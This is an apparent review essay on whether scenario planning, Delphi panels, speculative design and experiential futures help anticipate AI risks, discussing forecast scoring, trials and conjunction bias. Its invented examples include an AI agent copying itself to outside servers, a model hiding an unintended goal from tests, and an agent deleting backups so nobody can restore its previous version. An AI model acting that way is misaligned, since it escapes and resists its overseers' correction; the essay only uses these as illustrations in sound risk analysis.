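# Do scenario planning, Delphi panels and speculative design improve the anticipation of AI risks?

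## What are these methods, and how could one tell whether they work?

Structured foresight means using a set procedure to think about the future instead of relying on unaided judgement. Governments, companies and research groups use it to make decisions whose consequences will arrive years later, and to look for the dangers of a new technology, such as artificial intelligence (AI), before those dangers occur. The better-known procedures include scenario planning, the Delphi method, speculative design and experiential futures. They were developed in different places, and their users want somewhat different things from them, which makes it harder to tell whether they work.

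### The four methods

Scenario planning means building several internally consistent accounts of the future and testing decisions against each. Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist* traces it to the years after the Second World War and to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, the Californian research organisation that advised the US military. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell learned it partly from Kahn. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, reports that two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise Kahn led in 1967.

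An early trial that Wack (1985) described in *Scenarios* shows the basic method of scenario planning. Shell's French company faced two large unknowns: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would loosen the rules that favoured its national oil companies. Combining two answers to each question gave four scenarios. Wack thought the result nearly useless, because it only combined uncertainties that were already obvious. His later scenarios began by separating what was bound to happen from what was still open. For example, he wrote, if heavy rain has already fallen on the upper Ganges, one can say roughly which day the effects will reach each city downstream. The process produces a handful of stories, often with numbers attached. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) recount in *Living in the Futures* that Shell settled on two per round from 1989, because managers who got three were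 tempted to take the middle one as a best guess.

The Delphi method also came out of RAND. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, said its purpose was to get the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts. An organiser questions the experts anonymously over several rounds and returns a summary of the group's answers between rounds. A typical question asks for the date by which some technology will exist, and the output is the median answer with a spread around it. Anonymity is meant to keep dominant members from swaying the group. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, cited studies in which the member who talked most swayed a committee's opinion, whether or not that person knew the subject.

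In speculative design, designers make objects, images or stories from a possible future so that people can examine its consequences. Design fiction is the form that uses stories and fictional products. Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby developed the approach at the Royal College of Art in London from the late 1990s. For a 2007 exhibition, they made a series of robots to explore how living with such machines might affect people emotionally. In *A systematic literature review of the speculative design process*, Cardenas Cordova, Kelly and Rezayan (2025) reviewed 52 academic studies and found four common phases, which they called select, explore, transform and provoke. They also found that researchers use "speculative design", "design fiction" and "critical design" almost interchangeably, so two studies with the same label may have tried quite different things.

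Experiential futures stage a possible future so that people can walk through it, handle it or act in it. The method owes something to design schools, but its main early account is *The Futures of Everyday Life* (Candy, 2010), a political science dissertation from the University of Hawaii's futures programme. In 2006 Candy and his colleagues built four rooms, each showing a different Hawaii in 2050, for about 530 people at a public planning event. In one, uniformed guards received the visitors as refugees from drowned islands and had them swear loyalty to a puppet monarchy. In another, staff in white coats offered them gills or a prehensile tail. Each visitor saw two of the rooms and discussed the first in a small group before entering the second. The organisers' aim was this conversation, and the rooms gave visitors shared material for it. A staging can also take place in the street. *From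 hypothetical to hyperthetical* (Candy, 2018) gives the example of a *New York Times* dated the following year, which its makers handed to commuters in Manhattan.

### Naming harms, judging them, acting on them

A method could "improve anticipation" in three ways. It might raise coverage, the share of later harms that people had named beforehand. It might improve calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Or it might improve preparedness, meaning whether a warning led to action before the harm occurred. A method can do any one of these without the others.

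Coverage is the easiest to compute. Suppose a workshop names ten harms that AI might cause within five years, and a reviewer comes back after five years to check. (The harms and the outcomes are invented.)

| Harm the workshop named | Did it occur? |
|---|---|
| Fraudsters clone voices to rob bank customers | Yes |
| A chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice | Yes |
| Hiring software screens out qualified applicants by ethnicity | Yes |
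| An assistant leaks a client's private files | Yes |
| A trading agent sets off a market crash | No |
| A grid controller causes a regional blackout | No |
| A forged video changes the result of an election | No |
| An agent copies itself to outside servers | No |
| A model helps a novice make a pathogen | No |
| A military drone attacks its own side | No |

The reviewer also finds four harms that nobody at the workshop had thought of. The workshop had named four of the eight harms that occurred, so coverage is 4/8, or 50%. Precision, the share of listed harms that later occurred, is 4/10, or 40%.

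Suppose the same workshop runs for another hour and adds twenty entries, two of which are among the four harms it had missed. Coverage rises to 6/8, or 75%, and precision drops to 6/30, or 20%. Adding entries can never lower coverage, because the number of harms that occurred is fixed and the number of hits cannot fall. Precision falls whenever the additions come true less often than the original entries did (here 10% against 40%), which is usually the case because people tend to write down the likeliest things first. An organiser can therefore raise coverage just by asking for more entries. To interpret a study's finding that some method "found more risks", one needs to know how long the lists were.

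Whoever scores a workshop's entries must also decide beforehand how specific an entry has to be, because one as vague as "AI harms somebody" would cover everything without helping anyone.

Precision has a defect of its own. A workshop that put the blackout on its list because it saw a 5% chance of one made no mistake when the lights stayed on. To judge that entry fairly one needs the 5%, and a way to score it. The standard way is the Brier score, the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. For an event that either happens or does not, the form that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst) is

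$$B = (p - o)^2 + \big((1-p) - (1-o)\big)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) work an example in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. A forecaster says 90%. If the event happens, the score is $(0.9-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2 = 0.02$. If it does not, the score is $(0.9-0)^2 + (0.1-1)^2 = 1.62$. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.5 every time. The two squares are always equal, so $B = 2(p-o)^2$, and some researchers report only one of them. Their scale runs from 0 to 1 and all their numbers are half as large, which is worth checking before comparing two studies.

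Forecasters cannot expect to gain by shading their answers. If the true chance is $q$ and a forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

$$2(p-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)$$

The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy, which is zero only when $p = q$. The second is uncertainty that nobody can remove. A good Brier score requires more than calibration. A forecaster who answers every question with the base rate (how often similar events have happened) may be perfectly calibrated and still not help distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones. Forecasters who can tell them apart will score better.

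There is no formula for measuring preparedness, which requires that someone acted before the harm and because of the warning. The workshop could have named voice cloning and given it an 80% probability without any bank changing its identity checks. Or a bank might have changed its checks for an unrelated reason, in which case the workshop deserves no credit. To show preparedness, an investigator needs dated evidence of a decision, such as minutes, a budget line or a changed design, and some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different.

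### Why so few people have checked

Candy's rooms depict 2050, so nobody can compare them with events until then. Researchers who want results sooner ask about the near future. In the forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues entered, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. A method that works over three months may not work over ten years. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), who argue for more testing in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, point out that the range of possible events is much narrower over a short period. Without outcomes, evaluators have little evidence by which to judge a method. Dalkey acknowledged that when nobody can check a Delphi panel's answers, one can say only that opinions converge.

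Rare events cause a different problem, because a forecaster who underestimates the risk will usually get the better Brier score on a single question. If a catastrophe has a true chance of 5%, one forecaster might say 5% and another 1%. Nineteen times out of twenty the catastrophe doesn't happen, and the forecaster who said 1% gets the better score, 0.0002 against 0.005. The forecaster who said 5% comes out ahead only over many such questions, and nobody has that many about the worst failures of AI.

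Some warnings also lower their own score by preventing the harm they describe. Suppose the workshop's entry about an agent copying itself to outside servers had led a laboratory to tighten its security, and no agent escaped as a result. The reviewer would mark the entry "No". Precision would fall, the forecaster who had said 60% would score worse, and the workshop's one real success would be recorded as a false alarm. Evaluators can address this by checking what happened at comparable laboratories that never heard the warning, but usually nobody has done so.

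That is one case of a more general problem, the lack of a control condition, meaning a comparison group that does the same task without the method under test. An early RAND experiment that Dalkey described shows why such a group matters. The experimenters asked 23 people twenty almanac-type questions, gave them feedback on the group's answers, and asked again. Another eleven people answered the same questions twice with no feedback, not even a reminder of their first answers. On the second round, the eleven were as accurate as the 23. Without this comparison group, the experimenters could easily have credited the feedback with an improvement that seems to have come just from thinking about the questions again.

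Scenario planning has been tested even less. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a count of 23 distinct ways to build scenarios, few of which anyone has tested for effectiveness. They attribute this partly to some scholars' distrust of experiments on principle, because a laboratory removes the complexity that scenarios are meant to deal with. In a reply to critics under the same title, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) also concede a practical problem, which is that organisations differ, and the more of those differences a researcher tries to account for, the more organisations the study needs.

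Selective memory can also make scenario planning look more accurate than it was. By Wilkinson and Kupers's count, Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios by 2013, and it issued six scenarios in January 1973 alone. With that many scenarios, at least one will resemble what happened next, and people will retell that one. Shell's fame for having foreseen the 1973 oil shock grew largely out of articles that Wack published twelve years later. A fair count would include every scenario, among them "Carter Miracle" from 1977, in which the American president's moral leadership restores the world's confidence.

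### Which evidence deserves more weight

These difficulties suggest a rough ranking of the evidence, strongest first, by how well it can show that a method caused an improvement, though the weakest can hardly show this at all.

1. Randomised trials with real outcomes. Mellers and colleagues are the model: they assigned forecasters at random to different kinds of training and teamwork, then scored them on 199 questions about world events. Such trials are scarce, and the same researchers call evaluations of training "expensive, difficult, and seldom conducted".
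2. Controlled experiments that use a substitute for real outcomes, such as almanac answers, a set of hazards the experimenters already know about, or a change in people's confidence. The comparison is sound, but someone still has to argue that the substitute stands for the real thing.
3. Forecasts, lists or scenarios that people wrote down and dated, and that somebody later checked against events. These show how good the product was. With no comparison group, they cannot show that the method made it good.
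4. Case histories, above all those that insiders wrote once they knew how things had turned out.
5. Participants' own opinions, along with attendance figures.

Much of the support for the design-based methods is of the weakest kind. After the Hawaii event, 287 people filled in a questionnaire, and 60% of them strongly agreed that the rooms were thought-provoking and motivated them to act. Candy himself regretted the wording, which combined two different reactions, and an exit questionnaire cannot show what people did afterwards. The Royal College of Art, in its own account of the impact of critical design, cites an exhibition in New York with more than half a million visitors and a window display in London that close to two million people walked past. Those figures show how many people were exposed to the work, but not whether any of them foresaw anything.

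The order ranks studies by how well they establish cause, so a study can rank high even if its subject has little to do with AI risks. One of the tournament's questions was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. Italian prime ministers have left office many times, and a forecaster can look up how often. There is no such record for a failure mode (a specific way in which a system can go wrong) that no AI system has yet shown. A weaker study of how well a method anticipates AI risks may well be more useful here than a stronger study of political forecasting.

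### "But we are not trying to predict"

Many practitioners would object to this scoring. Wilkinson and Kupers write that Shell's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future"; its founders wanted plausible scenarios and avoided probabilities. Wack argued that planners should respond to bad forecasts by reasoning with the uncertainty instead of looking for better forecasts. In *Speculative Everything*, Dunne and Raby (2013) call prediction "a pointless activity". Candy was nearly certain that the real Hawaii of 2050 would not look like any of his rooms depicting it.

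Derbyshire and colleagues distinguish "small-world" uncertainty, where one can list everything that might happen and assign each possibility a probability, from "large-world" uncertainty, where nobody can complete the list. If the future of AI is a large world, assigning 100% of the probability to known failures leaves none for a failure nobody has thought of, and an excellent Brier score on the known ones is falsely reassuring.

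This complaint seems right about the Brier score, because a designer who states no probability cannot be miscalibrated, and it would be silly to mark a scenario wrong because 2050 turned out differently. But it does not apply to coverage or preparedness, and the same people do make claims about those. Dunne and Raby write that speculation lets people spot early the factors that may lead to undesirable futures, and deal with them or at least limit them. The *Harvard Business Review* introduced Wack's article by saying that Shell's managers had been ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. These are claims about how a method affects the people who use it, and they can be false. If speculation helps people spot trouble early, then compared with a group that spent the same afternoon just talking, a group that speculated should name more of the trouble that later comes, name it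 sooner, or change a plan it would otherwise have left alone.

Derbyshire and colleagues accept the large-world picture but still want the experiments, roughly because showing that forecasts fail under deep uncertainty does not show that scenarios succeed. A workshop may be worth holding for other reasons, such as bringing together people who never meet. But a safety team choosing between the workshop and another week of testing its model would be holding the workshop to anticipate risks, and it can reasonably ask for evidence that the workshop would help with that.

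## Does scenario planning improve judgement?

Scenario planning has had at least one rigorous test, in which researchers gave a short course in it to a randomly chosen share of several hundred forecasters and then checked whose forecasts were accurate. The course was much simpler than the scenario planning that companies and governments do, so this section describes the full procedure first.

### How an exercise runs

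Organisers vary the steps a lot. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* (2019), Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues followed the most popular version with four organisations. They first interviewed about six people in each. Workshop participants then listed the driving forces, meaning outside developments that could change how a decision turns out, and ranked them by impact and by uncertainty. Two forces that ranked high on both became the axes of a two-by-two grid, and each corner became a scenario. The researchers wrote the scenarios up as narratives and asked participants whether they were plausible, relevant and challenging. Finally, participants scored their organisation's existing strategies in each scenario, from 1 to 10, for risk and benefit.

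In this invented example, a bank has to decide whether AI agents may make payments for its customers. Its staff list the price of running agents, the skill of fraudsters, regulators' attitudes, whether software can reliably tell when an agent has gone wrong, and who has to pay for an agent's mistakes. They choose the last two as axes. The narrative for the worst combination might describe a day when thousands of agents pay the same forged invoice and the bank finds out from the newspapers. The staff then test three policies, and the verdicts are also invented.

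| Scenario | Agents pay freely | A person approves large payments | No agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring works, customers bear losses | Good | Acceptable | Poor |
| Monitoring works, the bank bears losses | Good | Good | Poor |
| Monitoring fails, customers bear losses | Poor | Acceptable | Good |
| Monitoring fails, the bank bears losses | Ruinous | Acceptable | Good |

The middle policy is seldom the best but never bad, and planners call such a choice robust. The bank can adopt it without agreeing on how likely each of the four scenarios is, which is much of the method's appeal. But the grid leaves out three of the five forces and anything nobody listed. For example, none of its scenarios includes an outage at the one firm that supplies every bank's agents.

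Real scenarios seem to have the same weakness. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017), a review of 137 articles, cites a check of 22 scenario studies, only half of which included any sharp break with the past, and a comparison of 13 scenario studies on the future of Russia, which mostly offered a best case, a worst case and more of the same. These findings are a poor sign for coverage, but neither check included a group thinking about the same subject without scenarios, so the method may still beat an ordinary discussion.

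### Accuracy

The randomised test took place in a forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues entered as the Good Judgment Project. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, they randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three training conditions and three ways of working. People worked alone, worked alone but could see the spread of everyone's forecasts, or argued online in teams of up to 25. They received about 45 minutes of scenario training, the same amount of probability training, or no training. Probability training taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Forecasters were scored on the 85 questions that closed that year.

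Scenario training beat no training (t = 3.25, p < .001), and probability training beat scenario training (t = 2.23, p = .026). A t value measures a difference relative to its chance variation, and with groups this large, a value beyond about 2 would be unusual if the training made no difference. The average Brier scores, which range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), show the size of the effects better. They cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

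| Way of working | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
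| In a team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In a team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Averaged over the nine comparisons, scenario training lowered the score by about 0.02 and probability training by about 0.05. Scenario training therefore helped, but very little. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would gain roughly the same 0.02 by assigning a probability of 56% instead of 55% to the outcome that happens.

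Scenario training helped teams in the first week of a question and made no difference midway through. In the last week, trained teams scored slightly worse, though this gap may be due to chance, since Mellers and colleagues report no separate test of it. One possible explanation is that teammates who argue already raise the alternative possibilities that the training tells people to look for. Teamwork had a larger effect than the training, improving the last-week score from 0.31 to 0.22 among untrained forecasters.

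It is also unclear which part of the scenario module improved the forecasts. The module told forecasters to imagine new futures and entertain more possibilities, but it also taught them to draw decision trees, not to overpredict change, and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Those last lessons could improve a Brier score without anyone imagining new futures. Nobody in the trial drew a grid or wrote four narratives, and the questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, whereas scenario planners often look decades ahead. In the second year, the project no longer tested scenario training on its own. In a later analysis of only those people who had worked alone and answered more than 30 questions, the two kinds of training did equally well, so the evidence that training helped is stronger than the evidence that one kind helped more than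 the other.

A newer randomised trial found no gain from evaluating scenarios. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 American firms, most of them very small, whose sales they could check in a payments company's records. Owners forecast their sales for the next three months and usually earned a bonus if they came within 10%, but only 18% of forecasts were that close. In two rounds of the survey, with about 1,200 responses each, the researchers had a random share of firms evaluate scenarios before forecasting, an idea based on the observation that good forecasters first consider the best and worst cases. Evaluating scenarios had no measurable effect on owners' optimism, on the share who came within 10%, or on how often sales fell outside the range owners had thought possible. Prompting owners to look up their own recent sales, however,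 raised the share within 10% by two percentage points, from 17.2%.

Bloom and colleagues did not register the scenario trial in advance. That usually counts against a study because researchers may search their data for an effect, but here they reported none. A more serious limit is that the exercise took only a few minutes in an online survey, much less than scenario planning normally involves, and the horizon was again only three months.

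### Confidence

Many supporters would say that scenarios are meant to correct overconfidence about the long run, not to improve accuracy over three months. Such overconfidence is certainly common. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) studied 2,000 national security officials and found that statements they thought were 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time. Of these officials, 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. Anything that reliably made such people less certain would improve their calibration.

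In two early experiments, scenarios had opposite effects on forecasters' confidence. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) describe both in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that MBA students who had used scenarios put wider ranges around their forecasts of figures such as profit margins and market shares, a sign of lower confidence. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

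Kuhn and Sniezek's result deserves more weight, because Schoemaker had no control group. Derbyshire and colleagues add that he did not assign students at random, that some of his questions concerned topics like Olympic medals, and that they failed to reproduce his finding in their own similar experiment. Still, both results could be right, because a range measures how far people think a number might stray, while a confidence rating measures how good they feel about their best guess. Someone who has worked through a detailed story about 2050 might widen the range and also feel better informed. The second effect is the worrying one, and Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's researchers, had found a related problem in earlier scenario exercises with experts. Neither experiment measured calibration, and a wider range is an improvement only if the truth used to fall outside the old one.

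Phadnis and colleagues studied scenario planning with working experts and real decisions. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing what to build for the next 30 years. The hosts chose the participants, who included heads of haulage firms and managers from planning departments. A few days before the workshop, each expert answered a questionnaire about the proposed investments. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of three or four scenarios. At the workshop, the experts discussed their scenario in a group and divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that scenario. Then all the groups met, heard each other's assessments, and filled in the questionnaire again.

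Average confidence barely changed. At a state transport department, experts were "highly certain" of 46% of their answers both before and after the workshop. At a seaport, where the researchers used a finer scale, average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. If these experts were as overconfident as the security officials, they were still overconfident after a full day of scenarios.

### Changing plans

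The answers themselves did change, 55% of them at the transport department and 70% at the port. These figures are easy to over-read because they count small changes in how firmly an expert said yes, as well as switches from yes to no. At the transport department, the share of yes answers fell only from 80% to 73%. There was also no control group, and people often answer the same question differently the second time for no particular reason. The port's finer scale would have picked up more of these changes, which may be why its figure is higher.

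Some of the changes followed a pattern, though. When port experts changed their minds about an investment that had looked useful in their own scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all changed answers. For investments that had looked wasteful, 69% of the changes went against them, compared with 53% overall. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so this is decent evidence that a scenario's content changes opinions, although it is slightly circular because the experts themselves had voted on what was useful. This influence doesn't clearly improve their judgement, since a region's need for a new rail line by 2040 doesn't depend on which scenario an expert was given. Everyone saw every scenario in the second half of the workshop, partly to correct for this.

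The experts who were most certain at the start changed their answers least often. In both workshops they changed about 36% of them, compared with nearly 70% for everyone else at the transport department. Part of this difference is an artefact, since someone already at the top of the scale cannot become more confident. But it also suggests that scenarios have the least effect on the people who most need to reconsider their views.

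The third workshop, at a federal agency, produced the most encouraging result. Its 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure, with options ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. They chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards, while their use of the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. For the bank, the equivalent of a flexible option would be an approval limit that staff can tighten overnight. When nobody can quantify a danger, a preference for reversible choices is probably more useful than a small gain in Brier score. But the experts could see in the questionnaire how flexible each option was, and they had spent the day hearing that some investments pay off only in some futures, so they may have given the answers they thought were expected. Flexibility also has drawbacks,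 and Phadnis and colleagues did not test whether the new choices were better.

Two laboratory studies also support the idea that scenarios make thinking less rigid. In 2013 Meissner and Wulf randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one, or none. Scenario use reduced framing bias, in which the wording of a choice sways the decision, and students who used scenarios rated their own decisions more highly. The framing result is some evidence of a benefit because the study had a control group, but the self-ratings are much weaker evidence. Derbyshire and colleagues object that the students were unlike managers and the task was unlike strategic planning, which limits how far the result generalises.

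In the other experiment, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, people played a strategy game over many rounds and had to abandon their approach partway through to succeed. Players who analysed several scenarios adapted better because the analysis strengthened their belief in a new strategy, though the benefit depended on how well they had been doing before. A safety team would want a similar ability to notice when an old plan has stopped working. But switching was always right in this game. A technique that makes people readier to drop a plan could do harm when the plan is still sound, and the experimenters would need a second game to test for this.

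### Companies that plan with scenarios

The best-known argument for scenario planning is still Royal Dutch Shell's experience with the 1973 oil shock. Phadnis and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they were using scenario planning by 1981, and Balarezo and Nielsen attribute much of the method's popularity to Shell. Unlike most case histories, Shell's account includes a believable path from scenario to decision. After several failed attempts to interest the rest of the company, the planners rebuilt the scenarios around what worried its line managers and asked them how they would respond to each one.

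Even so, the Shell case is one company's story, told mostly by insiders, with no comparison against oil companies that planned without scenarios. Balarezo and Nielsen also doubt that other organisations could repeat the success, because Shell spent years on many rounds of scenarios and had money, data and analysts that few can match. Derbyshire and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the method, argue that the field cannot rely on this episode forever.

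Comparisons across many firms have so far been no more convincing, though they ought to be. Balarezo and Nielsen found only two on scenario planning and company performance. In the first, a 2001 study of two British industries, firms that used scenario planning had slightly better financial results but did worse on some other measures. The sample was small, and successful firms may have more time for scenarios. The second relied on interviews with managers at nine companies.

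Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried harder to deal with cause and effect by measuring firms' foresight seven years before their performance. In 2008 they surveyed large European firms about their foresight practices and about how complex and changeable their markets were. They called a firm "vigilant" if its practices matched its needs, and later found performance data for 70 of the 83 firms. Vigilant firms made up 63% of those with the best profits in their industry and 24% of those with the worst. Their average profitability was 16%, against an industry average of 12%. Among the 42 firms with a stock-market value, that value had risen by 75% for vigilant firms, compared with 25% for the whole sample. It had fallen by 6% for firms with more foresight than their markets seemed to require.

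These differences are large, but they come from small groups of firms. The 5% of vigilant firms that slipped down their industry's ranking was a single firm, which implies a group of about twenty. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any gap above 15% as significant instead of testing for statistical significance. The questionnaire covered foresight in general, from market scanning to investing in start-ups, so the study cannot isolate the effect of scenario planning.

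In 2008 the relationship was reversed, with industry leaders less prepared than laggards. Rohrbeck and Kum take this as evidence that preparation needs years to pay off and that good performance was not producing the good foresight. But part of the prepared firms' later rise has a simpler explanation. If they started low, many would have improved anyway, because ordinary years tend to follow unusually bad ones. That alone wouldn't lift a firm above its rivals. Foresight may explain the rest, or firms in trouble in 2008 may have brought in new managers who changed many things, including their foresight practices.

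Surveys of participants before and after an exercise are cheaper and more common. Balarezo and Nielsen describe one of 129 people in ten firms that found mild signs of changed thinking, another that found no change in participants' views, and a third that had nine respondents. Such surveys cannot separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of anything else that happened in the meantime. They are probably biased in the method's favour, since people who have given up days to a project like to think it was worth it. This makes the null result of Chermack and colleagues stronger evidence than its small sample would suggest. They asked 42 people how agile their organisations were, before and after about four months of scenario work. None of the four average scores changed by more than 0.11 of a point on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers had wanted 45 people. They also ran the second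 survey as the last workshop ended, before anyone could have used what they had learned, so the result cannot rule out a delayed benefit.

### Are experiments the wrong test?

Some scholars of strategy would disregard most of these experiments. Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that researchers have to study real organisations instead of laboratory versions of them. On this view, a scenario exercise works as a whole, through weeks of conversation among people who must later act together, so researchers can't learn much by trying part of it on students.

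Derbyshire and colleagues reply with a comparison from medicine. Many diseases have several causes, and a patient may need both a drug and help with loneliness or money. Researchers still test each treatment alone, then test whether the two together do more than either. Derbyshire and colleagues also cite a study from 2000 of why managers cling to failing strategies. The researchers first studied company archives, which suggested that past success was to blame. They then gave two random groups the same task, but presented the company's record as good to one group and bad to the other. The experiment confirmed the effect of past success, though it didn't cover everything in the archives.

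This objection seems right, but it also weakens some of the evidence for scenario planning. If a few minutes of scenarios in an online survey are too unlike a real exercise for the null result among business owners to count against the method, then the forecasting tournament's 45 minutes of training, which included no grid or narratives, can hardly count as support. Derbyshire and colleagues have a similar difficulty with replication. They argue that context matters so much that a follow-up with a different result has not really failed to replicate the first study, but they also treat two such follow-ups, reasonably, as evidence against Schoemaker's explanation of how scenarios affect confidence.

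Practitioners have recently stressed making scenario planning a continuing practice. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that organisations get the full benefits only when they link scenario planning to their other processes. They may be right, and this would explain why single workshops show so little effect. But the claim is then about whole organisations over several years, where the evidence is weakest, and it gives a safety team with only one afternoon little reason to expect much from the exercise.

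A better trial would be hard to run inside a single company, because the managers who had the workshop would talk to those who had not. Derbyshire and colleagues suggest running the same exercise in several companies and looking for effects that recur. Phadnis and colleagues had no control group because their hosts wanted advice from every expert who had seen the scenarios. A simpler design would avoid this problem. The organiser would give everyone the first questionnaire, then ask a random half to answer it again just before they see any scenario, and the other half only after the workshop. Everybody would still attend, so the host would lose no advice, and comparing the two halves would show how many of those changed answers were just second thoughts.

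## Why can a detailed scenario distort estimates of probability?

The students in Kuhn and Sniezek's study felt more confident in their forecasts after using scenarios, although a story about the future contains no new facts about it. This is probably because adding causes, motives and other details makes a story more convincing, even though each addition makes it less likely to come true. The futurist Cascio (2011) wrote in *The Foresight Paradox* that a forecast can be completely accurate or completely engaging, but not both.

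### The conjunction rule

The probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Any future in which an AI agent leaks a company's files and the company goes bankrupt is also a future in which the agent leaks the files. The leak and the bankruptcy together therefore cannot be more probable than the leak alone, whether or not the two events are connected.

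The effect grows quickly as a story gets longer. In this invented example, each step has an 80% chance, given that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| A laboratory trains a model with a goal nobody intended | 80% |
| The laboratory's tests miss the goal | 64% |
| Staff let the model manage their research computers | 51% |
| The model copies itself to an outside server | 41% |
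| Nobody notices for a month | 33% |
| The copy shuts down a hospital network | 26% |

If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a probability of $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$. A reader who finds every step likely may well conclude that the whole scenario is likely too, when the odds are nearly three to one against it.

The result also depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. At 90% per step, the whole story has a 53% probability, and at 70% it has a 12% probability. Hardly anyone can tell 80% from 90% by intuition for events like these, so the 26% is a useful check on overconfidence but a poor estimate. It also covers only this one route to a shutdown. A hospital network could go down in many other ways, so a shutdown is more likely than this particular story.

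### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often violate the conjunction rule by judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Even doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics ranked the longer statement higher on average. When the researchers described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everybody ranked the statements correctly. The extra detail raised the estimate because it fitted the description.

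They then tried the same thing with forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half of the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The average answers were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood that an earthquake had caused. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

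Professional forecasters did no better. That July, the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios at work. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance, more than three times as high, that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. In a second question, the forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%.

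Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil effect was smaller because anyone who imagines a big fall in consumption already thinks of high prices. A detail has more effect when it gives a reason the reader hadn't thought of. For example, when they described a businessman under police investigation, 23% of students ranked "killed one of his employees" as more likely than "is a drug addict". When the first statement also included "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% ranked it as more likely. Stories about AI often contain this kind of detail. "An agent deletes the backups" may well seem less probable than "an agent deletes the backups so that nobody can restore its previous version", although the first statement includes every case of the second.

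Vivid stories can also lead people to underestimate a danger. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probability by scenario favours outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. If a system has 40 independent safeguards, each with a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%. No single failure would make a convincing scenario, so a team that judged the danger by its most convincing scenario would greatly underestimate it.

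### Imagining and explaining an event

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record, so imagining an outcome does not always raise expectations. Also explaining how the imagined result might come about made no difference in either experiment.

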